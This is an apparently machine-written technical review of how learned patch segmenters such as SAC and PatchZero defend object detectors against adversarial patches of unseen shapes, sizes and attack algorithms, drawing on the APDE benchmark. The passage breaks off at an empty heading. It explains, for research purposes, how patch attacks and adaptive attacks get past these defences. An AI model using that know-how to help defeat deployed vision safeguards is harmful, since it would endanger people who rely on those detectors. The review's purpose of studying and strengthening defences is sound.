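# How well learned patch segmenters find adversarial patches of unseen shapes, sizes and attacks

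## What does a patch segmenter learn, and in what ways can a patch be new to it?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer-vision model err. It may exist only in an image file or be printed and held up to a camera. It is usually conspicuous, and it is powerful because the attacker can give any pixel inside it any colour. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, produced a printable patch that made image classifiers output a class of the attacker's choice regardless of the rest of the scene.

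Object detectors soon became targets too. A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. An attacker can mount a hiding attack, which makes the detector miss an object that is there, or an appearing attack, which makes it report an object that is not. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) traces patch attacks from classifiers to DPatch, which degraded both the labels and the boxes of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. It then follows them to printed patches that people wear or hold to lower a person detector's confidence.

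Researchers usually report the damage as a fall in average precision (AP). *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual calculation. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, share only a third of that total area, so the prediction would fail. Lowering the confidence cut-off step by step then gives a curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found), and AP is the area under this curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes. Patch papers scale both from 0 to 100.

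For example, a detector might return four boxes for a photograph of four people, with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The 0.70 box is really a lamp post, and one person gets no box. The first two boxes bring recall to one half at full precision, and the last brings it to three quarters at a precision of three quarters. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, an AP of about 69. If the person in the 0.90 box then holds up a patch and the detector misses them, two correct boxes remain, with the lamp post ranked between them. AP falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3, or about 42. The more of those 27 lost points a defence recovers, the better it is.

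### The detect-and-remove pipeline

*DisPatch* (2025), which proposes a different approach, describes most earlier work on defending detectors as "detect and remove", meaning that it finds the patch, erases it, and runs the detector on what is left. The best-known version with a learned patch finder is Segment and Complete, or SAC, by Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021; presented at CVPR 2022). They erase the patch because detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence about it, so a small patch can disturb predictions some distance away.

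SAC starts from an image x, H pixels high and W wide. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network first designed to outline structures in biomedical images, converts x into a map of the same height and width, in which each entry is the probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. Entries above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives an initial patch mask. Shape completion, the subject of a later section, may then enlarge a partial mask. The last step multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by one minus the final mask M̂:

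x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − M̂)

The pixels that the segmenter marks turn black, the others stay as they were, and the cleaned image x̂ goes to the detector, which is not retrained. Liu and colleagues put SAC in front of a ready-made Faster R-CNN and, without training the segmenter further, in front of a second detector, SSD. This is convenient, but the result depends on the mask, because any patch pixels the segmenter misses still reach the detector and any harmless pixels it marks are removed from the scene.

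Older defences of this type find the patch by a fixed rule. Local gradients smoothing, for example, looks for regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Liu and colleagues argue that a learned segmenter is more powerful and can undergo adversarial training. That seems right, but a learned segmenter is limited by whatever its training examples happened to have in common, rather than by a designer's assumption about patches.

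SAC's training examples are narrow. For each of two datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead imagery), Liu and colleagues generated 55,000 adversarial images, 50,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. Every patch was a 100×100-pixel square, made with one attack algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), against that dataset's Faster R-CNN detector. PGD repeatedly computes how the detector's loss would change with each pixel of the patch, moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value outside the permitted range back into it. The permitted range depends on the pixel budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel in the patch. SAC's training used ε = 1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to no limit.

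The segmenter then learned by minimising per-pixel binary cross-entropy. With M as the true mask and M̂ here as the map of predicted probabilities, the loss is

L(M̂, M) = −Σᵢⱼ [ Mᵢⱼ log M̂ᵢⱼ + (1 − Mᵢⱼ) log(1 − M̂ᵢⱼ) ]

A patch pixel adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being part of a patch, and about 2.3 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1. During training, each adversarial image had a 30% chance of being replaced by its clean original, so that the network would also learn not to mark patches in clean images.

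In a second stage, which Liu and colleagues call self adversarial training, they trained the segmenter for one pass through the data on patches made to attack it. They used PGD to find square patches that raised the segmenter's loss, and trained it to mark those as well. This stage does not use the object detector, and it needs no human labels because the patch's placement gives the true mask. The stated aim was a segmenter that responds to any "patch-like" area.

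The benefit of the second training stage depends on the dataset. When the attacker optimised 100×100 patches against segmenter and detector together, the undefended COCO detector scored 14.4 mAP. A segmenter trained only on the first stage raised this to 18.7, and one trained on both stages raised it to 40.5. The first stage had evidently taught the segmenter to recognise PGD patches as they ordinarily look, and an attacker could optimise patches to look different while losing little of their effect on the detector. On xView the second stage helped far less, raising mAP from 11.1 to 15.4.

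The complete defence gave strong results for 2022. Its COCO mAP was 49.0 on clean images and 45.0 under 100×100 patches from an attacker who ignored the defence. An attacker who took the defence into account lowered it only to 44.0, while the four rival defences in the same comparison scored between 15.9 and 18.6. But these tests used square patches made with PGD, much like the training patches, so they provide little evidence about how well the defence handles other kinds of patches.

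### Why shape might transfer and texture might not

There are decent reasons to expect such a network to cope with patch shapes outside its training set. The loss adds up errors pixel by pixel and has no term for the patch's outline. A convolutional network also applies the same filters at every position. If its output for a pixel depended only on pixels within five rows and columns, about four fifths of the pixels in a 100×100 square patch would have only patch around them, much like pixels in the middle of a large triangle or circle. And because the segmenter outputs a map, it can mark a triangular patch as a triangle, which a defence that draws rectangular boxes around patches, such as NAPGuard, cannot do.

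The argument is not conclusive, because a U-Net combines fine detail with much coarser views of the image, which can be wide enough to include the corners and straight sides of a whole patch. The network could therefore use squareness as evidence, though work on other tasks suggests that it probably relies on something else. Zhang and Mazurowski (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, found that segmentation networks typically rely on features other than shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection tend to classify by texture. However, it also reports that when shape and texture conflict in the training images, networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. SAC's training images contain no such conflict.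 Every patch in them is both square and covered in PGD texture, so either cue would lower the loss, and only a test on other shapes can show which one the network uses.

If the segmenter learns texture, it is less likely to find patches made by new attack algorithms. The training loss rewards any feature that separates PGD patches from ordinary photographs, and patches from another algorithm may not share that feature. Many attacks add a smoothness term to their objective, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and produces broad blotches of colour instead of fine noise. Others search the outputs of a generative model for a picture of, say, a dog that also fools the detector. All of these are adversarial patches because of their effect on the detector, but a segmenter can only identify them by their appearance.

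A segmenter trained on patches that were each optimised for one image and one location may not recognise universal patches, which have to work on many images. Liu and colleagues defend training on the first kind because it is strictly stronger. That is fair as a claim about harm to the detector, but a universal patch solves a different optimisation problem and may well look different. There is also no obvious easy remedy. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which studies the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains a patch at all, found robustness difficult to obtain from standard data augmentation or added noise.

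### Six ways for a patch to be new

"Unseen" is vague unless we say how a patch differs from the training patches. It can differ in at least six ways, and the patches in SAC's training set vary little in any of them.

| Respect | SAC's training patches | What Liu and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Squares | Rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses of about the same area |
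| Size | 100×100 pixels | Squares with sides of 75 to 125 pixels on COCO and 50 to 100 on xView |
| Number | One per image | One per image |
| Pixel budget | ε = 1 | Smaller values of ε, on xView only |
| Attack algorithm | PGD, against one detector and then against the segmenter | DPatch and MIM, a gradient attack with momentum |
| Printing and photographing | None | Photographs of printed patches, with a separately trained segmenter |

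These differences may cause different kinds of failure. A new shape changes the patch's boundary but not its texture. A new size changes how much of the patch fits into the network's field of view, and a very small patch has few pixels for the segmenter to detect. Several patches in one image may not affect the segmenter, which classifies individual pixels, but they can cause errors in any later step that assumes there is only one. A lower pixel budget makes the patch fainter. At ε = 0.1, no colour value can change by more than a tenth of its full range, so the underlying picture shows through. The fainter patch is harder to find but has less effect on the detector. A new attack algorithm changes the texture, which by the argument above is the change most likely to matter.

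Printing and photographing a patch change several of these at once. A square sheet seen at an angle no longer looks square, its apparent size depends on distance, and the printer, the light and the camera all change its colours. Liu and colleagues treated this as a separate problem. They used APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of sixty printed patches, and traced the patches by hand to get pixel-level masks. They trained a larger U-Net on 742 of the photographs and tested on 138 photographs of six patches that were not in the training photographs. The share of photographs in which the patch made the detector report the attacker's chosen object fell from 7.97% to 2.17%.

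Those percentages correspond to 11 photographs and 3, a small base for any conclusion. The test shows some transfer from one group of printed patches to another within a single collection. It does not show whether the segmenter trained on digital squares would find a printed patch, because Liu and colleagues did not use that segmenter here.

### New patches and adaptive attacks

Distinguishing a patch that is merely new from one built to beat the defence requires a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe this as a statement of the conditions under which a defence should be secure, typically in terms of the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a patch defence, the capabilities include the shape, size, number and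 pixel budget of the patches.

They also conclude that an attack that exceeds a defence's stated limits may be useful research but does not break the defence. On that principle, a triangular patch could not break a defence whose stated limits covered only square patches. But the abstract of the 2022 SAC paper says that the defence "generalizes well to unseen patch shapes, attack budgets, and unseen attack methods", so later tests of new shapes and new algorithms test a claim made in the paper.

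*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Against SAC, this means optimising the patch through the segmenter and the detector together. One obstacle is the 0.5 threshold, because a small change in a pixel almost never flips a mask entry from 0 to 1, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Liu and colleagues got round this with a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients.

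A patch designed years ago to hide people from a YOLO detector may be entirely new to SAC without being adaptive. Running a large collection of such ready-made patches does not make the test adaptive either. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) rejects this use of the term by the developers of a defence, who had run a fixed set of attacks, reported the worst result, and called the procedure adaptive.

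A patch can also be both new to a segmenter and adapted to evade it. The 2022 tests with new shapes, lower budgets and other algorithms all used adaptive attacks, which makes SAC's good scores in them more impressive. If a segmenter misses a patch made without any knowledge of it, the fault lies in what the segmenter learned. Carlini and colleagues call success against such non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient for a defence.

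### The APDE benchmark

For several years, the main evidence on SAC came from the people who built it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents the main independent check, the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE). It tests 11 defences, including SAC, on patches from 13 attacks and 11 detectors.

The 94 patches come from 13 attacks. Eight of the attacks produced one patch for each of the 11 detectors, giving 88 patches. The other six patches come from a rectangular "cloak" attack on two detectors and four attacks on one detector each. The 13 attacks are not all independent, since three are the same method with different update rules and two more come from one paper on adversarial textures. The patches still vary far more than those in SAC's training set. They include smooth patches, pictures of dogs from two attacks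 that use generative models, a circular sticker and a dog-shaped patch.

Zheng and colleagues applied each patch to 1,000 images from the test portions of COCO and INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset, which produced 94,000 images of 416×416 pixels. For hiding attacks, they attached a copy of the patch to every labelled person. For appearing attacks, they placed patches 30 to 80 pixels long at random positions in pictures without people. All the patches are universal, and the attacker had full access to the detector. In the main comparison the attacker ignored the defence, so those results measure how well the defence handles new patches but not adaptive attacks. Separate experiments cover adaptive attacks, images with one, two or three patches, and 540 photographed frames of 30 patches at different distances, angles and light levels.

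The main score is AP for the class "person" at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The benchmark also measures how much each defence's mask overlaps the true patch mask, so readers can judge how well a defence locates the patch separately from how well it restores person detection.

Zheng and colleagues ran SAC with the weights and parameters that Liu and colleagues had released. APDE therefore tests transfer, because the segmenter was trained on one square PGD patch per image, and APDE has cloak, texture and dog patches, several to an image. SAC raised average person AP from 30.74 to 60.88, compared with 92.70 on clean images. It recovered about half of the lost points, versus nearly nine tenths in the corresponding 2022 COCO test.

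The two fractions are not strictly comparable. APDE scores one object class, while the 2022 test averaged over many. APDE's hiding patches also sit on the people, so even a perfect mask blacks out part of each person and cannot restore the full clean score. A typical APDE image differs from SAC's training images in attack algorithm, number of patches and placement at once, and sometimes in shape, so the overall average does not show which difference lowered the score. The scores for individual attacks, shapes and sizes are more informative about this.

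## Does a segmenter trained on square patches find other shapes?

To isolate the effect of shape, a test must change the patch's outline while keeping the attack algorithm, the patch's area, its placement and the detector the same. The papers introducing two defences report tests close to this design, and in both, a segmenter trained on square patches handled other shapes well. SAC does much worse in APDE's comparison of five shapes and almost completely fails on a rectangle, but each shape comes from a different attack, so the shape may not be the cause.

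### SAC against five other outlines

Liu and colleagues attacked SAC with rectangular, circular, diamond, triangular and elliptical patches, without retraining its segmenter, which had been trained on square patches. Each patch had the same area as a square with sides of 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels. The attack used adaptive PGD and placed one patch at a random position in each image.

Matching the areas matters because a larger patch lets the attacker control more pixels. A circle 100 pixels across has 79% of the area of a 100×100 square, so a defence might do better against the circle just because the attack is weaker. A circle with the same area as the square is about 113 pixels across.

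Liu and colleagues report strong robustness for all five shapes, though the caption of their results graph lists only rectangles, circles and ellipses. In their supplement, they describe the performance as "surprisingly good". The graph has no printed values, so it is hard to state exactly how much each shape reduces performance. For comparison, the same kind of adaptive attack with 100×100 squares left SAC at 44.0 mAP on COCO and at 22.1 on xView, where the undefended detector scored 5.3.

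The result is expected if the segmenter relies on local texture. If only pixels within five rows and columns affect its output, as assumed earlier, 81% of the pixels in a 100×100 square are surrounded only by patch. For other shapes of the same area, the figure is about 78% for a circle, 76% for a 200×50 rectangle and 74% for a diamond. The shape would therefore not affect the segmenter's output for most pixels in these patches. A 400×25 strip would be a harder test, because the figure drops to 59%.

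The adaptive attack makes the result more convincing. If the segmenter relied on a square outline to detect patches, a triangular patch would already be harder to detect, and PGD could then adjust its pixels to hide it completely. Liu and colleagues' attack evidently could not do this.

However, the test measures the whole defence, including shape completion, which assumes that patches are square. For these shapes, SAC blacked out every pixel that either the segmenter or the completion step had marked, so completion could cover parts of a triangle that the segmenter had missed but could not remove correctly marked parts. Completion may have helped considerably, as it raised SAC's score against 100×100 squares on xView from 15.4 to 22.1. A good score on triangles therefore does not show whether the segmenter found the whole triangle or found only part of it and completion covered the rest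 with a square.

### PatchZero, a segmenter without shape completion

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, WACV 2023) tests a similar defence without a completion step. Its segmenter is a PSPNet, a network that combines views of the image at several scales. PatchZero widens the mask by a few pixels, fills it with the dataset's average colour, and passes the image to an unchanged model. The steps after segmentation don't depend on the patch's shape, so if the defence works on new shapes, it is because the segmenter can find them.

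Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero on square patches only and tested it on Dynamic APRICOT, which contains diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches. They attacked a Faster R-CNN detector with 100 steps of masked PGD, which is PGD confined to the patch region. The attack reduced the undefended detector from 27.33 mAP on clean images to 0. With PatchZero, the detector still scored 27.33 on clean images and reached 20.67 under attack, recovering about three quarters of the lost mAP.

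The missing quarter may not be due to the unfamiliar shape. Some of it is probably unavoidable, because a patch also hides whatever lies behind it. The true-mask ceiling, the score a detect-and-remove defence would reach if given the exact patch mask, would show how much. Xu and colleagues report no such ceiling for Dynamic APRICOT, but they do for 120×120 square patches on PASCAL VOC, another object-detection dataset. On those patches, the exact mask recovered 88% of the lost AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. PatchZero recovered 84% against an attacker who ignored the defence and 75% against an adaptive one.

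The result on new shapes is therefore about as good as PatchZero's result on squares under adaptive attack. The comparison is rough because the images, patch sizes and attack settings differ. It also depends on whether the attack on Dynamic APRICOT was adaptive, which Xu and colleagues do not specify. If it was not, the corresponding figure for squares is 84%, and the change in shape could explain some of the larger gap.

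The score also combines results for three shapes, so PatchZero could be considerably weaker on one than on the others. It probably doesn't fail completely on any of them. If the shapes were equally common, a complete failure on one would reduce the score to roughly two thirds of the clean score, or about 18 mAP, which is below the observed 20.67. Xu and colleagues show accurate masks for one example of each shape.

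A patch's shape might have a small effect on accuracy even when the segmenter recognises the patch. Xu and colleagues' PatchZero segmenter found 98.8% of patch pixels on a set of aerial photographs under adaptive attack, and they observed that the missed pixels, especially at the patch's border, could affect accuracy. A 200×50 rectangle has a quarter more border than a square of the same area. Widening the mask by a few pixels should remove most of the effect of this extra border.

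### Five shapes from five attacks

Zheng and colleagues compared the defences in APDE on patches described as square, rectangular, circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-patterned. "Cartoon-patterned" describes the picture on the patch more than its outline. The table shows person AP with SAC and the box-drawing defence NAPGuard.

| Patch | Attack | AP with SAC | AP with NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | T-SEA, designed to transfer between detectors | 48.89 | 78.54 |
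| Rectangular | AdvCloak, optimised under simulated bending and stretching | 4.17 | 52.21 |
| Circular | AdvSticker, designed to make a model report a chosen class | 40.42 | 75.49 |
| Dog-shaped | UPC, a camouflage pattern that disrupts both labels and boxes | 52.36 | 74.09 |
| Cartoon-patterned | LAPs, designed to look harmless to people | 54.20 | 77.36 |

For most of this table, a higher AP must mean a better defence, because hiding attacks lower the person AP. Zheng and colleagues' main paper also treats a higher AP as better against hiding attacks, but their caption for this table says that a lower AP is better. The caption does fit their separate test of appearing attacks, in which a high AP means that the detector keeps reporting people who are not there.

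The circular patch makes this more confusing because it pushes a model towards reporting a person, which is the aim of an appearing attack. It comes from the 2017 work by Brown and colleagues that introduced the adversarial patch, and Zheng and colleagues set its target class to "person". They probably scored it on images of real people, like the other patches, and not as an appearing attack, where lower scores are better. In the appearing-attack test, the undefended detectors scored at most 35.43 and NAPGuard brought every score down to 1.04 or less, so a score of 75.49 with NAPGuard would be very strange on that scale. But a patch that imitates a person may not be very good at hiding one, and a detector might do fairly well against it with no defence.

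The columns need an undefended score beside them, because a defended AP of 50 is excellent if the attack alone had reduced the detector to 5, but useless if the attack had left it at 50. Zheng and colleagues give an undefended AP of 36.57 for T-SEA in another comparison, so SAC gains about 12 points on the square patch. They give no undefended AP for the other four patches.

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested SAC on patches from the attack that produced the cartoon patches. With the YOLOv3 detector, SAC raised mAP by 32 points, from 15.67 to 47.75. If the undefended score in APDE was similar, SAC gained far more there on the cartoon patch than on the square one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, SAC gained more on the square T-SEA patches, where mAP rose by 47 points, from 24.29 to 71.43. If the two evaluations do rank the patches differently, neither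 ranking is strong evidence about the effect of shape.

The detector used in the APDE comparison is also uncertain. SAC's score of 48.89 on the square patch equals its lowest YOLOv3 score in the main comparison, which suggests that the detector was YOLOv3. But NAPGuard's 78.54 is below its lowest YOLOv3 score there, 82.58.

### Why SAC fails on the rectangular patch

SAC scored 4.17 on the rectangular patch, far below 20.62, its lowest score for any of the 11 detectors in APDE's main comparison. Rectangles have the same straight sides and right-angled corners as the squares SAC was trained on, and Liu and colleagues had already found it robust to rectangles made with PGD. Yet SAC scored 52.36 on the dog-shaped patch, which has a much less familiar outline.

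SAC scored 48.89 on T-SEA squares that were also attached to people, so the patch's placement does not explain the failure either. The most likely remaining cause is the texture of the AdvCloak patch. AdvCloak bends, scales and rotates the patch during optimisation so that it will survive real-world distortion, and the resulting pattern may look little like the PGD patches in SAC's training set. Retraining the segmenter on a varied collection that excluded AdvCloak raised its score on this patch to 71.29, so the network can segment it. No test in APDE puts the AdvCloak texture on a square, so the rectangle's proportions could still contribute, or could matter only in combination with the texture.

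The score also indicates how strong the attack was. SAC did not change the clean AP of any of the 11 detectors, so it seldom marks harmless parts of an image. If it missed the cloak patch, the detector would have received nearly the same image as with no defence, and the undefended AP would also be about 4. On that assumption, NAPGuard raised AP by around 48 points on the rectangular patch, compared with about 42 on the square one. The rectangular patch may therefore be one of NAPGuard's better results, even though its score there is its lowest in the table.

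Zheng and colleagues instead conclude that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles, which they attribute to its rectangular boxes and its training on only rectangular patches. The scores only partly support that conclusion. NAPGuard's AP on the circular, dog-shaped and cartoon patches is 1 to 5 points lower than on the square, but for all three it is more than 20 points higher than on the rectangle.

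A box is a fairly safe way to cover an irregular patch. The smallest upright box around a circle contains the whole circle, but about 21% of the box is background. For a diamond, 50% is background. A defence that uses boxes therefore removes too much of the scene when it finds an irregular patch, while a segmenter that misses part of the patch leaves adversarial pixels in the image. When the patch is on a person, the box may also hide more of that person, which could explain a loss of a few points even if NAPGuard found every patch.

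### Evidence that irregular shapes are harder

Wang and colleagues report that SAC fails completely on irregularly shaped patches, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. The disagreement comes partly from how Wang and colleagues score masks. They count a patch as located only if the predicted and true masks pass the 0.5 overlap threshold that AP applies to boxes. A mask that covers 45% of a patch and nothing else counts as a miss, although it removes nearly half of the adversarial pixels.

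SAC located only 1.42% of the cartoon patches by this standard but still raised YOLOv3's mAP by 32 points, so a defence can give substantial protection even when it scores poorly on this measure. Partial masks are a plausible explanation, because an attacker optimises a patch as a whole and the fragments left unmasked may have much less effect. SAC still clearly segments the cartoon patches badly, since it located 28.47% of T-SEA patches by the same standard. But the cartoon patches differ from SAC's training squares in texture as well as outline, so the low figure does not show that an irregular outline caused the problem.

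An attacker can also choose the patch's shape. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) tested an attack that optimises the patch's shape and location separately for each infrared image. The paper's defence, which learns to detect people and patches together, still identified the patches effectively. It was trained on randomly generated patches, so the result is evidence that a varied training set can prepare a model for adversarially chosen shapes, but it offers little evidence about a segmenter trained only on squares.

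### The effect of shape alone

A segmenter trained on square patches seems to find compact patches of other shapes nearly as well as squares when the attack algorithm is close to the one used in training. PatchZero gives the clearest evidence about the segmenter itself because it has no completion step, while SAC's test covers adaptive attacks. Both defences were tested by their own developers, and neither paper gives a numerical score for each shape, so performance could be several points lower on triangles or diamonds without contradicting the published results.

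Zheng and colleagues reran Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack as part of APDE and found that it easily bypassed SAC. SAC's robustness to adaptive patches of new shapes may therefore hold only under conditions like those of the original test, which placed one patch at a random position in each image. Even so, the change of shape probably doesn't explain SAC's worst failure, since SAC handled rectangles well when PGD had produced their texture.

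## What happens when patches are larger, smaller or more numerous than in training?

A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to control, hides more of the scene, and may require the segmenter to mark a larger region than any in its training images. Each of these can lower the detector's score, but only a drop caused by the last is a failure to generalise. SAC's scores fall as patches grow, but unfamiliar size seems to be a small part of the reason, at least for patches close to the training size.

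### SAC's size test

The 100×100 patches in SAC's first training stage each covered 4% of a 500×500 image. Liu and colleagues ran their adaptive attack with square patches of several widths. The table gives mAP for the undefended detector, the segmenter without shape completion, and the full defence. The clean scores were 49.0 on COCO and 27.2 on xView.

| Dataset and patch width | Undefended | Segmenter alone | Full SAC | Share of lost mAP that full SAC recovers |
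|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75 | 19.8 | 41.5 | 43.6 | 82% |
| COCO, 100 | 14.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 | 86% |
| COCO, 125 | 9.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 75% |
| xView, 50 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 85% |
| xView, 75 | 7.1 | 17.6 | 23.0 | 79% |
| xView, 100 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 77% |

SAC recovers at least three quarters of the loss at every size. On xView it does best at 50 pixels and worst at 100, the size it was trained on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar sizes are the main problem. On COCO, the scores at 75 and 100 pixels differ by less than the variation between runs with different random patch positions, and only the 125-pixel patches cause a clear drop.

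However, the test only covers patch sizes that the defence was set up to handle. The completion step uses a list of possible patch widths: 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for COCO, and the same list without 125 for xView. Liu and colleagues tested only listed widths, up to the largest on each list, so they did not try a width between two listed values, such as 90 pixels, or one above the maximum. They also tuned the completion step on xView patches of 50, 75 and 100 pixels, the same three widths they later tested. They did not test 25-pixel patches, although both lists include them.

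The segmenter has no such list, so its scores without completion are better evidence about generalisation. On COCO it recovered 75% of the lost mAP at 100 pixels and 68% at 125, a modest decline for a patch with 56% more area. However, Liu and colleagues do not give the size of the patches in the second training stage, in which the segmenter was trained on attacks against itself. If those patches varied in size, the segmenter may already have been trained on patches of 75 and 125 pixels.

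### What a perfect mask cannot recover

As patches grow, SAC can lose accuracy because the segmenter misses more patch pixels or because the patch hides more objects, which even a perfect mask cannot recover. Liu and colleagues show examples of both, and report that SAC very rarely misses a patch completely. In a third kind of failure they show, the detector mistakes the black square left by the defence for a television.

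The true-mask ceiling, which is the score when the true patch mask replaces the segmenter's prediction, separates the segmenter's errors from other causes of lost accuracy. The table shows this ceiling for PatchZero in the PASCAL VOC test by Xu and colleagues. AP here is averaged over several overlap thresholds, which gives lower scores than the 0.5 threshold alone.

| Condition | AP |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.2 |
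| Attack, no defence | 6.5 |
| Attack, exact mask | 43.0 |
| Attack, PatchZero's learned mask | 41.5 |
| Adaptive attack, PatchZero's learned mask | 35.1 |

When the attacker ignored the defence, PatchZero scored 7.7 points below the clean score. Even the exact mask would have scored 6.2 points below it, so a perfect segmenter could have gained only 1.5 points. The gap from the clean score therefore overstates the segmenter's shortfall about fivefold. Under the adaptive attack, the learned mask falls further behind the exact mask, scoring 7.9 points lower.

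The ceiling depends on the detector and on what the defence does with the marked pixels. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks, which could raise the ceiling. In the PASCAL VOC test, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the scene still showed through the patch, and an exact mask removes that information along with the attack.

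Measurements only partly support the expectation that the ceiling falls as patches grow. In image classification, Xu and colleagues found that an exact mask left accuracy 0.2 points below the clean score for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, and 5.1 points below it for patches covering 9% of an aerial image, but the two tests also used different datasets and classifiers. On video clips, the ceiling was slightly higher for patches covering 10% of the frame (93.07%) than for those covering 5% (91.58%), but the gap amounts to three of the 202 test clips and is probably noise. Object detection should be more sensitive to patch size, because a classifier needs only enough of the scene to choose one label, while a detector has to find every object, including any small enough to disappear under the patch.

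Liu and colleagues report no ceiling for SAC, so the drop at 125 pixels on COCO can only be divided roughly between objects hidden by the patch and errors by the segmenter. When the attacker ignored the defence, SAC scored 3.3 points below the clean score at 75 pixels, 4.0 at 100 and 8.3 at 125. If hidden objects caused all of this loss, and it grew in proportion to the patch's area, a loss of 4.0 points at 100 pixels would become about 6.3 at 125, less than the 8.3 observed. With the SSD detector, the losses at the same three sizes were 5.3, 5.6 and 10.2 points, a similar jump, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The segmenter may therefore be somewhat worse at patches larger than those it trained on. But a larger patch is also more likely to cover an object completely, so the loss from hidden objects could grow faster than the area.

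PatchZero was trained on patches of varying size, and Xu and colleagues argue that patch size has little effect on its performance, except when patches hide objects. Their video results support this. Under adaptive masked PGD, PatchZero was 9.9 points below the ceiling with the 5% patches and 10.4 points below it with the 10% patches, so doubling the area hardly changed how much its mask errors lowered performance.

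### Patches scaled to the object

*AntiStyler* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, tests SAC on COCO with patches of many sizes. Each patch was 30% to 50% as wide as the shorter side of the target object's box, so few would have exactly matched a width on SAC's list. The test excluded images in which the patch did harm only by covering part of the scene. These images were identified by comparing the detector's predictions on the attacked image with its predictions when a black mask covered the patch.

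Under masked PGD, SAC raised mAP from 22.3 to 35.5, compared with 45.8 on clean images. It recovered 56% of the lost mAP, well below the 75% to 86% in its developers' COCO tests, even though those tests used adaptive attacks. The unexpected patch sizes may explain the gap, but other differences could too. Each patch sat on the object the detector had found with the most confidence, some patches were circular, and resizing a patch to fit an object can blur the fine noise that PGD produces.

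### Better detection, lower AP

In APDE, Zheng and colleagues found that defences detect larger patches better but end up with lower person AP. They present the result only as graphs, so the size of the effect is hard to state. The two findings are compatible because a larger patch gives the segmenter more to recognise, but also hides more of the person and is a stronger attack wherever the mask is incomplete.

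Patch size also affects how APDE measures detection. For image n, let TPₙ be the number of patch pixels that the defence marks, FPₙ the number of harmless pixels that it marks, and FNₙ the number of patch pixels that it misses. Zheng and colleagues calculate two overlap scores over N images:

SmIoU = Σₙ TPₙ / Σₙ (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

NmIoU = (1/N) Σₙ [ TPₙ / (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ) ]

SmIoU pools the pixels of all images before dividing, so images with large patches dominate it. NmIoU is the average of the overlap for each image, so every image counts equally.

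A defence could miss nearly every small patch and still have a fairly high SmIoU. Suppose one image contains a 100×100 patch and the defence marks 8,000 of its 10,000 pixels. A second image contains a 20×20 patch, which the defence misses entirely. If it marks no harmless pixels in either image, SmIoU is 8,000/10,400, or 77%, while NmIoU is the average of 80% and 0%, or 40%. If the defence had marked the small patch perfectly, SmIoU would have risen only to 81%, but NmIoU would have risen to 90%.

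SAC's SmIoU is higher than its NmIoU, which would be expected if it finds large patches more reliably than small ones. Zheng and colleagues add that SAC tends to draw small masks that stay within the patch. PAD, a defence that needs no training on patches, has a lower SmIoU than NmIoU because it marks large areas of background, which weigh heavily in SmIoU, the pooled score. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both false alarms and patch size, and cannot be used to measure either one alone.

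SAC scored low on patches from the T-SEA attack even by the more favorable measure, with an SmIoU of 21.22%. If it marked few harmless pixels, it found only about a fifth of the patch pixels. The texture of these patches is also new to SAC, so size alone may not explain the low score.

A small patch that escapes the segmenter can still do harm. On xView, 50×50 patches covering about 1% of a 500×500 image cut the undefended detector's mAP from 27.2 to 8.4. Distance seems to weaken printed patches, however. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs, person AP rose from about 60 to 85 as the distance increased to nine metres. The patch covers the same share of the body at any distance, but the camera records less of its detail from farther away.

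### Patches that cover most of a person

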